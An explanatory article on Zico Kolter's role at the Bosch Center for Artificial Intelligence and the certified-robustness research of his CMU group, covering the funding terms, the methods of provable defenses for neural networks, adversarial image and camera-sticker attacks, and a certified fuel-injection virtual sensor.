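# Zico Kolter's work with the Bosch Center for AI, and his lab's ties to industry

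## Kolter's appointment at Bosch and how it was arranged

Zico Kolter is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) who studies how to make machine learning systems reliable. In 2018 he became chief scientist of AI research at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence (BCAI), part of the German engineering group Bosch. He kept his university post, an arrangement usually called a dual appointment. At the same time, Bosch agreed to sponsor research projects at CMU that Kolter would direct.

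Kolter received his doctorate from Stanford in 2010 and joined the CMU faculty in 2012. He was still an assistant professor when Bosch announced his appointment in June 2018. He was promoted to associate professor the following month, according to Qualcomm (2025), the chipmaker whose board he has since joined. He has headed CMU's Machine Learning Department since mid-2024. His research group, the Locus Lab, works on machine learning, optimization and control, with applications in energy. Much of its work concerns neural networks, models that pass numbers through many layers of simple calculations and learn from data how to weight those numbers.

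Bosch supplies parts to carmakers and also makes factory equipment, consumer goods and building technology. It founded the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence (BCAI) on 1 January 2017 to bring AI into its products and plants. An undated Bosch factsheet, *Research on artificial intelligence*, puts the planned investment at about €300 million by 2021 and the staff at about 150, in Renningen in Germany, Bengaluru in India, and Sunnyvale and Pittsburgh in the United States. BCAI describes its research focus as "safe, robust, secure and explainable AI".

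### What a proof of robustness is

A car backing toward a wall might use six ultrasonic sensors in its bumper to measure distances, and a neural network to turn the six readings into one answer, "stop" or "keep going". The perturbation set is the range of changes to the input under which the network must still answer correctly. If each reading may be off by up to 1%, the set contains every combination of six errors in which none is larger than 1%. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In the car, it would be a set of six readings, each within 1% of the truth, that turns "stop" into "keep going". Dirt or cold could in principle push the readings to the same values, so this matters even if nobody is attacking the car.

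Testing cannot rule out such a combination. Trying eleven values per sensor, in steps of 0.2%, means checking about 1.8 million combinations and still misses the values in between. Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change within the perturbation set can alter the model's answer or, if the answer is a number, move it by more than a stated amount.

For a simple model, the proof takes one line. Suppose the network only computed a weighted sum of its readings, s = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₆x₆, and output "stop" whenever s was above zero. Changing each reading by at most 1% can lower s by at most 0.01 × (|w₁x₁| + … + |w₆x₆|). If s is larger than that, no such change can alter the "stop" output. Real networks stack many such sums, with a nonlinear function after each layer, and their exact worst case soon becomes impractical to compute, so the joint research of the Locus Lab and Bosch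 dealt with looser bounds that take less computation.

Any such proof covers only the perturbation set, so it doesn't apply to a sensor caked in mud that reads 30% too long. Kolter acknowledged this limit in his staff profile, Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Zico Kolter*, where he wrote of classifiers provably robust to "(certain classes of)" attacks. The proof also shows only that the answer stays the same, which doesn't help if the answer was wrong to begin with.

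A maker of car parts has reason to want this on top of good test scores, because a test score is an average over the cases that happened to be in the test. A camera system that errs once in 100,000 frames would get through a test of 10,000 images without a mistake about nine times in ten. At 30 frames a second, the same camera processes 100,000 frames in under an hour of driving. A supplier puts one model into very many cars, or onto an inspection line that runs day and night, so even rare errors happen often. Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Academic Collaborations* lists automated driving, optical inspection and manufacturing as uses for the CMU research, which fit this reasoning. Bosch did not explain it this way when it hired Kolter, though. Christoph Peylo, then the global head of BCAI, spoke in general terms of "safe, robust and secure AI for Bosch products and services".

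### The terms of June 2018

Kolter joined BCAI in 2018. The common impression that he joined in 2017 probably comes from the center's founding date. Bosch gives April 2018 as the start of its collaboration with CMU on robust deep learning, and the two institutions announced the appointment on 27 June 2018 in nearly identical texts. The university's version was titled *CMU Partners with Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence To Accelerate AI Research* (2018). BCAI had no Pittsburgh lab in 2017, and Bosch's June 2018 announcement presented the lab as the center's new, fourth location.

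The announcement contained three commitments:

- Bosch would provide more than $8 million to sponsor research at CMU through 2023. A local newspaper report, TribLive's *Bosch launches AI center at CMU, invests $8M in university research*, described this as spending over five years, which makes about $1.6 million a year.
- Bosch would build a team of up to 20 AI experts at its Pittsburgh technology center by the end of 2019. About 100 people already worked there on other subjects, such as connected devices and cybersecurity.
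- Kolter would direct the sponsored projects at CMU and contribute to Bosch's worldwide research as a "principal member" of BCAI, while continuing to teach and do research on the faculty.

Kolter therefore ran projects at the university that Bosch, his other employer, paid for. How much influence this gave Bosch depends on who chose the projects, who owned any patents, whether Bosch could hold back a publication, and how Kolter was to divide his time. Neither version of the announcement includes these details. BCAI promises on its collaborations page to "foster scientific exchange and promote publication", but this general policy does not establish the terms of the contract.

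Being chief scientist also did not make Kolter the head of BCAI. Yasser Jadidi was its global head of AI research from 2017, according to Bosch's *Dr. Yasser Jadidi*. In Pittsburgh, Christopher Martin, the Bosch engineer who ran the company's research center, also guided the BCAI lab's operations, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *A Deeper Commitment to Carnegie Bosch Institute*. Kolter seems to have directed the science while others handled management.

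### What came of the plans

Some of what Bosch announced clearly happened. The Pittsburgh lab opened, and Kolter worked there. The publication list on Kolter's website includes a 2018 paper with the Bosch researchers Frank Schmidt and Jan Hendrik Metzen, and later papers with Devin Willmott, a BCAI research scientist.

The best evidence that the money arrived is Kolter's own statement in L4DC's *Zico Kolter*, a speaker biography for a conference on learning and control. He called CMU his full-time role and added that "BCAI also generously provides funding for much of the research in my group." He gave no percentage and named no other funders. The biography still lists him as an assistant professor, so it probably describes the first year or so of the arrangement and doesn't show how much the group depended on Bosch by 2021 or 2023.

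Neither Bosch nor CMU appears to have published how much Bosch paid in total or how many people it hired in Pittsburgh. The factsheet's figure of 150 staff is the total for all four sites. The $8 million is separate from a later $3 million gift from Bosch to the Carnegie Bosch Institute, which the company and the university set up in 1990 and which funds CMU projects in several fields.

Bosch used this model again at CMU in 2021, when Anthony Rowe, a professor of electrical and computer engineering there, joined the company as chief scientist for spatial computing.

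### Bosch's other university partnerships

BCAI made agreements with several universities around the same time. The one most like Kolter's is in Freiburg, where Frank Hutter leads the machine learning lab. Hutter works on automated machine learning (AutoML), software that designs and tunes models with little human help. Like Kolter, he received both a title and funding from Bosch.

| University | Start | Academic lead | Lead's role at Bosch | Money announced | Subject |
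|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | April 2018 | Zico Kolter | Chief scientist of AI research | Over $8 million through 2023 | Robust deep learning |
| Freiburg | December 2018 | Frank Hutter | Chief Expert for AutoML, as a consultant | €6.4 million through 2022 | Automated machine learning |
| Tübingen | November 2018 | None named | None named | None stated for the lab | Data-efficient and safe deep learning |
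| Amsterdam | November 2016, extended March 2022 | Jan-Willem van de Meent and Theo Gevers | None named | None stated | Computer vision, generative models, causal learning |

The Freiburg funding averaged about €1.6 million a year from its start to the end of 2022, close to what Bosch promised CMU. The University of Freiburg (2019) announced it as funding for Hutter's "basic research", while BCAI describes the partnership's aim as "Bosch-relevant methods" for use in its manufacturing. Both descriptions can be true of the same project, but the difference is a reason to be wary of inferring a research agenda from either partner's publicity.

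The other two partnerships depend less on one person. In Tübingen, Bosch set up its own lab on the university campus, next to Cyber Valley, a large AI consortium of research institutes and companies in which Bosch separately planned to invest €7 million. In Amsterdam, the university and Bosch run a joint lab, headed by university staff, with ten doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher. The Tübingen program also included safety research, so Kolter's group was not Bosch's only academic partner on the subject. The CMU arrangement differed in Kolter's standing inside the company. BCAI came to list him as its "Scientific Lead for BCAI Research", a wider brief than Hutter's.

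### Changing titles and an uncertain end

Kolter has had two titles at Bosch. The company first called him chief scientist, and it used the full form, "Chief Scientist of AI Research", when a paper he co-wrote won an award at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning. BCAI's collaborations page lists him as "Senior Chief Expert in Robust Deep Learning" and scientific lead. The page mentions an event of March 2022 and still calls him an associate professor, a rank he left in mid-2024, so the newer title was probably in use at some point between those dates. From August 2024 most biographies shorten it to "chief expert", but ThinkND's *Meet the Speaker*, a biography for a 2024 lecture series at the University of Notre Dame, still calls him chief scientist. Bosch has not explained whether his duties changed with his title.

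No end date for the role seems to be public, and biographies from 2024 and 2025 disagree on whether he still held it. When Carnegie Mellon University named him department head in June 2024, it wrote that he "has also served" in industry roles including the one at Bosch, which doesn't make clear whether he was still there. Two months later, when he joined OpenAI's board, the university's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* described him as "currently" at Bosch. So did SCAI's *Zico KOLTER* (2025), a profile from an AI conference in Singapore in April 2025, and Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, from the software company's conference that year.

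These mentions are weaker evidence than they seem, because organizers often reprint old biographies. The Singapore profile repeats the university's wording from 2024, and Datadog's matches the undated text on Kolter's homepage, which still describes him as a chief expert at Robert Bosch, LLC. Qualcomm's press release of September 2025 used the ambiguous "has served" for both Bosch and C3.ai, a software company he had already left. Qualcomm's proxy statement of January 2026, *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), states that Kolter had "previously served as Chief Expert at Robert Bosch". A formal document for a shareholder vote deserves more trust here than a conference page. The role had most likely ended by January 2026, and perhaps some time before. Even on the earliest end date the evidence allows, Kolter's link to Bosch seems to have lasted at least until the promised sponsorship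 ran out in 2023.

The later history of the Pittsburgh lab is just as poorly documented. Bosch's factsheet still lists it among BCAI's sites, but only the factsheet's company description, with figures for the end of 2025, seems to be up to date, since the factsheet also mentions investment planned "by 2021". No dated account of the lab's work in 2025 appears to be public. In January 2026, Bosch's job advertisement *AI Research Scientist* (2026) described AI research in Pittsburgh on foundation models (large general-purpose models) that combine several kinds of data, on sensing, driver assistance and AI agents, with "robust AI systems" as one application area among several. Bosch's *Research Scientist* (2026), advertised in February, was for a Pittsburgh group that builds "safe, robust, and adaptive" robots and factory systems. Another February advertisement, preserved on a job board as ResumeGeni's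 *Research Manager* (2026), is for the leader of a team working on radar, sound and vibration signals. It names CMU as an example of an academic partner and does not mention BCAI, so Bosch may have moved the center's Pittsburgh work into its general research organization. It also asks the new manager to "live by ROI mindset" and to tie research targets to the product roadmap.

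## Training networks with a proof of robustness

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, by Eric Wong of CMU, Frank Schmidt and Jan Hendrik Metzen of BCAI, and Kolter, appeared in May 2018, a month after Bosch and the university began their collaboration. It is about certified training, which means training a network to reduce a proved bound on its worst-case error, not only its ordinary error. Wong and Kolter had developed a method for this at CMU in 2017, with funding from the US defense research agency DARPA. That method worked on small networks, and the four researchers reduced the computation it required enough to use it on networks more than ten times larger.

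### The method of 2017

An image classifier typically computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. The margin is the correct label's score minus another label's score. If the margin stays above zero for every other label and every change in the perturbation set, none of those changes can alter the output.

Finding the smallest margin exactly is hard because of the network's ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. When a unit's input could fall on either side of zero, an exact method may have to consider both cases. Fifty such units allow about 10¹⁵ combinations.

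Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, approximated the network instead of representing it exactly. Suppose a unit's input a lies between ℓ and u, where ℓ < 0 < u. Plotted against a, the unit's output is a bent line, flat until a = 0 and then rising to u. Wong and Kolter replaced this line with a triangle. The bent line forms the two lower sides, and the upper side runs from (ℓ, 0) to (u, u). The output can then be any value in the triangle, which means it is at least 0, at least a, and at most u(a−ℓ)/(u−ℓ). Units that are always on or always off need no approximation.

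The triangle contains every output the real unit can produce, so a margin that stays positive with triangles also stays positive in the real network. Finding the smallest margin becomes a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and constraints. Solving one for every image and every rival label would still take too long during training, so Wong and Kolter used the dual, a companion problem in which any solution that meets its constraints gives a lower bound on the margin. They showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces such a solution. The calculation is differentiable, so ordinary training software can adjust the weights to raise the bound.

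As a small example, suppose a network has two ReLU units and an input change d between −1 and 1. The units compute ReLU(1 + 2d) and ReLU(1 − 2d), and the margin is 4 minus their sum. Each unit's input ranges from −1 to 3, so each output can reach 3. Bounding each unit separately gives a margin of at least 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, which is too low to certify the answer. But the outputs can't both reach 3 at once, since one needs d = 1 and the other d = −1, and the triangles account for this because their bounds depend on d. With ℓ = −1 and u = 3, the upper edge of each triangle has slope 3/4, so the outputs are at most ¾(2 + 2d) and ¾(2 − 2d). When these are added, d cancels and the sum is at most 3. The margin is therefore at least 1, which certifies the answer, and in this example the bound is exact.

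The bound isn't always exact. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(1 + 2d), and the margin is 0.5 plus one output minus the other. The outputs are always equal, so the true margin is always 0.5. But the linear program gives each unit its own triangle and does not require the outputs to match. At d = −0.5, where both units have an input of zero, it can set the first output to 0 and the second to 0.75. The bound is then 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the method fails to certify an answer that no change could alter. A missing certificate therefore doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists. Training on the bound reduces this problem. Wong and Kolter found the bound far tighter on networks trained this way than on random or ordinarily trained ones.

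They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and let every pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network trained in the ordinary way misread 1.07% of the test digits, and a strong attack raised that to 81.68%. The network trained on the bound misread 1.80%, or 4.11% under the same attack, and its certified error was 5.82%. The highest error rate that any attacker could cause within that limit was therefore between 4.11% and 5.82%.

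The method's drawback was the amount of computation it required. The triangles require values of ℓ and u for every unit, which Wong and Kolter computed layer by layer with the same kind of bound. This takes a separate pass through the network for each input value and for each unit whose sign is uncertain. In the worst case, the total computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units, because doubling the units doubles both the number of passes and the computation in each pass. Training the small digit classifier took about five hours on one graphics card, 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

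### Metzen's work on attacks and detection

Metzen had approached the problem by studying attacks and how to detect them. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), he and three co-authors attached a small second network to an image classifier to estimate the probability that an input was adversarial. They trained the classifier as usual, then generated an adversarial example from each training image. With the classifier's weights frozen, they trained the detector to distinguish the original images from the adversarial ones. Because an attacker might know about the detector, they also trained it on examples built to fool it, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner still found a way around the detector, though not a trivial one, according to *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via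 Observer Networks* (2020).

A second project was closer to Bosch's products. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) attacked networks that assign every pixel of an image to a class such as "pedestrian". They found barely visible noise patterns that fooled the networks on almost any image. One kind removed all the pedestrians from the network's output and left the rest mostly unchanged.

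Metzen thus brought experience with such attacks on street scenes and with a defense that other researchers had broken. Wong and Kolter had cited the detector as evidence that even noticing an attack is difficult. Their certificate can also be used as a detector, by flagging every input whose answer it cannot certify. This raises false alarms, but it cannot miss an adversarial example made by a change within the perturbation set. Wong and Kolter thank Schmidt in the published version of their paper for comments on an earlier draft.

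### How the joint paper made the method scale

The 2017 derivation assumed a simple chain of layers. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past several others and add it back in later. Wong and colleagues rebuilt the bound from interchangeable parts that they called dual layers. For a perturbation set in which each input value may change by at most ε, the margin is at least

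J = −ν₁·x − ε‖ν₁‖₁ − Σ hᵢ

Here x is the input, and the vectors ν come from a "dual" network that runs backward from the output, starting with the negative of the weights that define the margin. At the input it arrives at ν₁, and ‖ν₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of ν₁. The first two terms have the same form as the one-line proof for a weighted sum: the value at the actual input, minus the most that any allowed change can take off it. Each layer then contributes its own h:

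- A linear layer with weights W and constants b multiplies the vector ν that reaches it by the transpose of W and contributes h = ν·b.
- A ReLU layer multiplies each unit's entry by 0 if the unit is always off, by 1 if it is always on, and by u/(u−ℓ) if it could be either. Each uncertain unit adds −ℓ·max(ν, 0) to h, using the entry after multiplication. Since ℓ is negative, this lowers J, and it is the price of the triangle.

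In the first example above, the backward pass starts at −1 and reaches each of the two units as 1, which the slope reduces to 0.75. The input weights 2 and −2 then cancel, so ν₁ is zero. This leaves J = 4 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 1. The 4 is the constant in the margin, one 1.5 comes from the constants inside the units, and the other comes from the triangles.

A skip connection stays in the dual network but runs in the opposite direction. Once a programmer has supplied a dual layer for each type of operation, software can assemble the bound for any architecture built from them, much as it assembles derivatives. How tight the bound is depends on the operations used. Batch normalization, a common step that rescales a layer's values, fits the scheme only if one treats the scaling as fixed, and Wong and colleagues found that including it loosened the bound.

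Dual layers alone did nothing about the quadratic cost, which comes from computing sums of absolute values such as ‖ν₁‖₁ for every unit. The researchers replaced these sums with random estimates during training. If one multiplies the entries of a vector by independent random numbers from the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails, and adds up the results, the total also follows a Cauchy distribution. Its spread equals the sum of the entries' absolute values. Repeating this r times and taking the median size of the totals therefore gives an estimate of ‖ν₁‖₁:

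‖ν₁‖₁ ≈ median(|ν₁·R₁|, …, |ν₁·Rᵣ|)

Each random vector requires one pass through the dual network. With the number of vectors fixed, usually at 50, the number of passes no longer depends on the size of the network, and the amount of computation grows linearly with that size. In a test on a single layer, the exact calculation ran out of memory at roughly 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate still worked with 4.2 million. On MNIST, 10 random vectors were enough for a test error comparable to that of exact training, and each pass through the training data took less than a minute. The estimate guides training but doesn't prove robustness. The exact bound can be computed afterward, when the computer no longer needs to store gradients.

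The remaining change, cascades, addressed a side effect of certified training. Raising J means keeping ‖ν₁‖₁ small, which pushes many weights to exactly zero and leaves much of the network unused. Wong and colleagues therefore trained several networks in sequence, each on only the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. A new input goes through the networks in the same order until one can certify its answer.

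### Results and their price

On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1, the best certified error fell from 5.8% to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, it fell from 80% to 36.4% for changes of up to 2/255, or two of the 255 brightness steps in each color channel. The 80% was fairly easy to beat because it came from a method by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues that, as Wong and colleagues described it, verified existing networks without certified training.

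Larger networks account for only part of the gain. On MNIST, the same small architecture Wong and Kolter had used reached a certified error of 4.48% with the exact bound and no cascade, so better training settings probably helped too. A larger single network reached 3.7%. On CIFAR-10, the best single network reached 46.1%, and the cascade lowered that to 36.4%.

This improvement came with a loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 cascade got 35.9% of them wrong, compared with 31.7% for the single network. Its certified error was only half a percentage point above its ordinary error, so small changes to the images could cause few additional mistakes.

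The cascade's certificate also has a logical gap. Suppose the first network certifies "stop" for a set of bumper sensor readings. If the readings shift slightly, within the perturbation set, that network is guaranteed to still answer "stop". But it may no longer certify the answer, because the shifted readings can be closer to the point where the answer changes. The cascade then discards the answer and passes the readings to the second network, which might certify "keep going". An attacker could in principle exploit this on inputs that Wong and colleagues counted as certified. The single-network figures of 3.7% and 46.1% do not have this problem, so they are the safer measure of what the researchers proved.

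The guarantees were still weak for larger changes. At 8/255, the size most common in tests against actual attacks, the best cascade had a certified error of about 71%, compared with 90% for random guessing among ten classes. The best defense without a proof had an error of 53% under the attacks known at the time. Wong and colleagues also had no result on ImageNet, the much larger photo collection that was the standard test for image classifiers, and acknowledged the "irony of a paper with 'scaling' in the title" that stopped at CIFAR-10. Their largest CIFAR-10 network had about 107,000 hidden units and took some 28 hours to train.

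They also noted that more efficient computation would not settle which changes a network ought to withstand. A limit on how much each pixel can change simplifies the mathematics, but it does not cover rotated images or the specially made glasses that had fooled face recognition. Kolter and Bosch researchers later returned to this question when they applied certified training to an engine sensor.

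### Certified training since 2018

Interval bound propagation, which Wong and Kolter had rejected, turned out to be better for training than their own bound. It limits each unit separately, the calculation that gave −2 in the first example. Wong and Kolter had tried it on a random network whose true output lay between 1.81 and 1.85. It gave a range from −11.68 to 13.47, and they called such bounds "essentially vacuous". Later researchers got better results by training on these loose intervals than on tighter bounds. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the intervals being smoother, which makes them easier to train on. Training also changes the network until the intervals fit it much more closely, so the test on a random network was a poor guide to how well they would work in training.

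Interval training still reduced ordinary accuracy a lot, and current methods rely less on interval bounds. They train on a mixture of the loss on the most damaging input that an attack can find, which underestimates the worst case, and the loss given by the interval bound, which overestimates it. This mixture doesn't prove robustness, so after training a separate program called a verifier looks for a proof, splitting uncertain ReLU units into their "on" and "off" cases where necessary. De Palma allowed the verifier up to ten minutes per image. Verifiers still rely on linear bounds of the same general family as Wong and Kolter's.

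The latest gains come from distillation, in which a network learns partly from the outputs or internal values of another network, called the teacher. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used a teacher trained against attacks but without a proof of robustness. They compared their method with the leading alternatives. The table shows the lowest certified errors from that comparison beside the 2018 results, with each model's ordinary error in brackets.

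| Test and largest change | 2018, single network | 2018, cascade | Best in Melis and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.7% (1.1%) | 3.1% (3.1%) | 1.5% (0.8%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.1% (31.7%) | 36.4% (35.9%) | 34.9% (20.8%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2% (71.3%) | 71.0% (70.8%) | 59.6% (45.2%) |

At 2/255, certified error is only 1.5 points lower than the 2018 cascade's, but ordinary error is 15 points lower. Both are about 11 points lower than the single 2018 network's. Provable robustness still comes with higher ordinary error. The teacher at 2/255, which had the same architecture, had an ordinary error of only 11.3%, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each. Larger problems also remain hard for this family of methods. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with changes of at most 1/255, De Palma certified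 correct answers for 14% of the images.

The best result at 8/255 comes from SortNet, a different type of network whose design limits how fast its output can change. If the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input, L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. When the size of a change is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, the network's answer stays the same for every change up to the margin divided by √2·L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of ten years of such networks, notes that this certificate takes just one run of the network. A small valid L is hard to find, since multiplying the constants of the individual layers usually gives a figure that is far too large. Researchers therefore design each layer to have a constant of 1. In *LipNeXt* (2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, also at CMU, trained such networks with one to two billion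 parameters and improved on earlier certified results for ImageNet, a dataset the 2018 paper could not attempt.

Randomized smoothing is a different approach that scaled to ImageNet. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, credits Cohen and colleagues, who included Kolter, with establishing the method for input changes measured by Euclidean length. The method adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p under noise of standard deviation σ, it cannot change for any shift in the input shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the safe distance is about 0.58. The proof treats the network as a black box, so the network can have any architecture. However, the guarantee holds only with high probability, because p is estimated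 from samples, and each answer takes many runs of the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times faster, along with higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its method replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation, so the results depend on the accuracy of that approximation.

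## From image noise to cameras and engine sensors

The 2018 paper on certified training left open which changes a network should withstand, beyond a small, fixed amount per pixel. If a photograph shifts by one pixel, a person sees no difference, but some pixels can go from black to white. Wong, the paper's first author, later listed "specifying changes" as one of four parts of his research in *The Reliability Stack for Machine Learning*. Schmidt, who works on adversarial machine learning according to Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Frank R. Schmidt*, studied the question with Kolter in three more papers in 2019 and 2020. Each paper defined the perturbation set, the changes a network should withstand, differently. Only the last paper, about an engine sensor, included a proof that a network they had trained was robust.

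### Counting the cost of moving brightness

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treated an image as a fixed amount of brightness spread over the pixels. They measured a change to an image by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to rearrange the brightness of one image into the other. The work is the sum of ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ over all pairs of pixels, where Πᵢⱼ is the share of the brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between those pixels.

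In an image with ten white pixels on the left and black everywhere else, moving one white pixel to the black spot next to it shifts a tenth of the brightness by one pixel. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 0.1, although two pixels have changed as much as a pixel can. Moving 5% of each white pixel's brightness to a black pixel 20 columns to its right changes no pixel by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the distance is 0.05 × 20 = 1. A Wasserstein limit of 0.1 allows only the first change, while a limit of 0.05 per pixel allows only the second.

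On CIFAR-10, an attack within a distance of 0.1 cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Wong and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which means training on images altered by an attack. This raised accuracy under the attack to 76%, but accuracy on unaltered images was only 80.7%. The accuracy of a network from the 2018 paper, certified for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, fell only from 66% to 61%, even though nobody had trained it for this kind of change.

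That was a test result, however, and the 2018 proofs do not carry over to Wasserstein changes. They use the lowest and highest value of each pixel to work out the range of each ReLU unit. In the example above, a distance of 0.1 is enough to turn any one of the ten white pixels black, so each pixel's range runs from 0 to 1. A proof built on these ranges has to cover the image in which all ten go black at once, and therefore cannot give a useful guarantee. Wong and colleagues concluded that certificates for Wasserstein changes would need methods that don't depend on such ranges.

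Their attack was also much weaker than it could have been. Each step changes the image to increase the network's error, then has to bring it back to the nearest point within the perturbation set. Finding that point exactly took too long, so Wong and colleagues added a smoothing term that made the problem easier. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, found that this approximation pulled images too far back. In one test, a point that should have landed at a distance of 0.5 landed between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on the amount of smoothing. With an exact method, they cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4% at a distance of only 0.005. The older attack left it at 85.7% with Wong and colleagues' original smoothing setting, and at 65.6% with less smoothing.

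The smoothing probably also misled them about what the attacks look like. They had noticed that the changes followed the shapes in each picture and so seemed more natural than ordinary pixel noise. Wu and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by adding a lot of smoothing. Without it, the attack moved just a few pixels.

A separate problem was that the definition scales every image to the same total brightness before comparing them, so a dimmed image counts as unchanged. When Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, divided the brightness of the MNIST digits by 30, the network that Wong and colleagues had trained against Wasserstein attacks misread 86% of them. A stronger attack also reduced the corresponding CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20% at a setting where the 2019 attack had left it at 82%.

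### Dots on a camera lens

Earlier physical attacks had mostly changed the object in front of the camera, for instance with stickers on a stop sign. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) put a mostly transparent sticker with small dots on the lens, so that one pattern affects everything in the camera's view.

Through the lens, each dot appears as a faint, blurry spot that tints part of the picture. The perturbation set consists of the images that up to ten such spots can produce. Li and colleagues took the spots' size, opacity and softness from photographs of real dots, so only their positions and colors could vary, with ten colors to choose from. This set is far smaller than one where every pixel can change separately. The same spots also have to work on many pictures of an object, taken from different angles and distances.

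The researchers attacked a standard ImageNet classifier whose weights they knew. They measured the targeted fooling rate, the share of images to which the network gave the particular wrong label the attacker wanted. Two of the main results come from digital tests, in which they added the spots to ImageNet photographs by computer:

- With ten spots, the network labeled 49.6% of keyboards as computer mice.
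- With six spots, accuracy on the "street sign" class fell from 64% to 18%, and the targeted fooling rate was 33%. Both attack figures are averages over 50 different wrong labels.

The test with real six-dot stickers used five videos of 1,000 frames each, showing a keyboard, a street sign or a coffee mug. On average, the network gave the attacker's label in 52% of the frames and the correct one in 27%. The abstract describes the 49.6% attack as "physically-realizable", so readers could easily mistake that figure for the video result.

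Li and colleagues gave no results for the same videos without a sticker, so the 27% doesn't measure how much the sticker reduced accuracy. The 52% is better evidence, because odd camera angles alone would rarely make a network output the attacker's label out of 1,000. The test was still small, with five videos of three kinds of object.

The realistic limits on the dots made a big difference. When the researchers ignored them, a digital attack made the network label 83% of street signs as "projector", but it used colors and opacity that a printed sticker could not reproduce. A perturbation set that is too broad can therefore exaggerate the danger, whereas the Wasserstein definition missed some of it by leaving out brightness. The researchers chose the position of every dot to cause errors, so the study doesn't show how ordinary dirt on a lens affects a classifier. They did not test a defense.

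### A virtual sensor for fuel injection

The engine paper, *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020), came closest to Bosch's own products. Its authors included Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, as well as Tim Schneider and Joerg Schmitt of Robert Bosch GmbH, the group's main company. They trained a virtual sensor, a model that estimates a quantity from other sensors' readings instead of measuring it directly, to estimate how much fuel enters an engine during a short interval. Better estimates can make an engine safer and more efficient.

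The model takes a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another, whose value hardly changes during the interval. Wong and colleagues did not say what the two sensors measure. They used 20,000 data points for training and 1,000 for testing. The network had one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units because it had to be small enough for an engine controller.

They based the perturbation set on noise they had observed in the sensors. Each reading in the series could be off by up to 1%, and the reading from the second sensor by up to 0.1%. Since they had scaled all inputs to between 0 and 1, these limits appear to be percentages of the full range rather than of each reading, so the allowed error would be proportionally larger for small readings.

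The 2018 method had certified labels, and this problem needed a bound on a number. Wong and colleagues used the same bound twice, once to find a value ℓ that the network's output cannot fall below under any allowed noise, and once to find a value u that it cannot exceed. If y is the true amount of fuel, the squared error is then at most

max((ℓ − y)², (u − y)²)

This works because the point in a range farthest from y is always one of its ends. Suppose the true amount, y, is 0.50 and the output must stay between 0.46 and 0.57. The squared errors at the ends are 0.0016 and 0.0049, so no allowed noise can cause a squared error above 0.0049. Certified training minimizes this worst-case value across the training data.

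The network was also small enough to check exactly with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit that could be either on or off gets a variable that must be 0 or 1, which captures the unit's real behavior instead of the earlier method's triangle approximation. Finding the exact worst case for all 1,000 test points took 15 to 20 minutes per network.

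The table shows the mean relative error, the average size of the error as a percentage of the true amount. The attack searched for damaging noise in ten steps, while the exact check found the worst case.

| Training method | No added noise | Random noise | Noise found by attack | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% |
| Standard, with random noise added to the training data | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% |
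| Certified | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% |
| Certified for the upper range only | 6.53% | 8.21% | 34.26% | 35.55% |

Certified training cut worst-case error by almost two-thirds but raised ordinary error by about four percentage points. It also made the fast bound on worst-case error nearly exact. The bound was 16.84% for the certified network, whose true worst-case error was 16.51%, while the standard network's bound of 50.09% was about 4.5 points too high.

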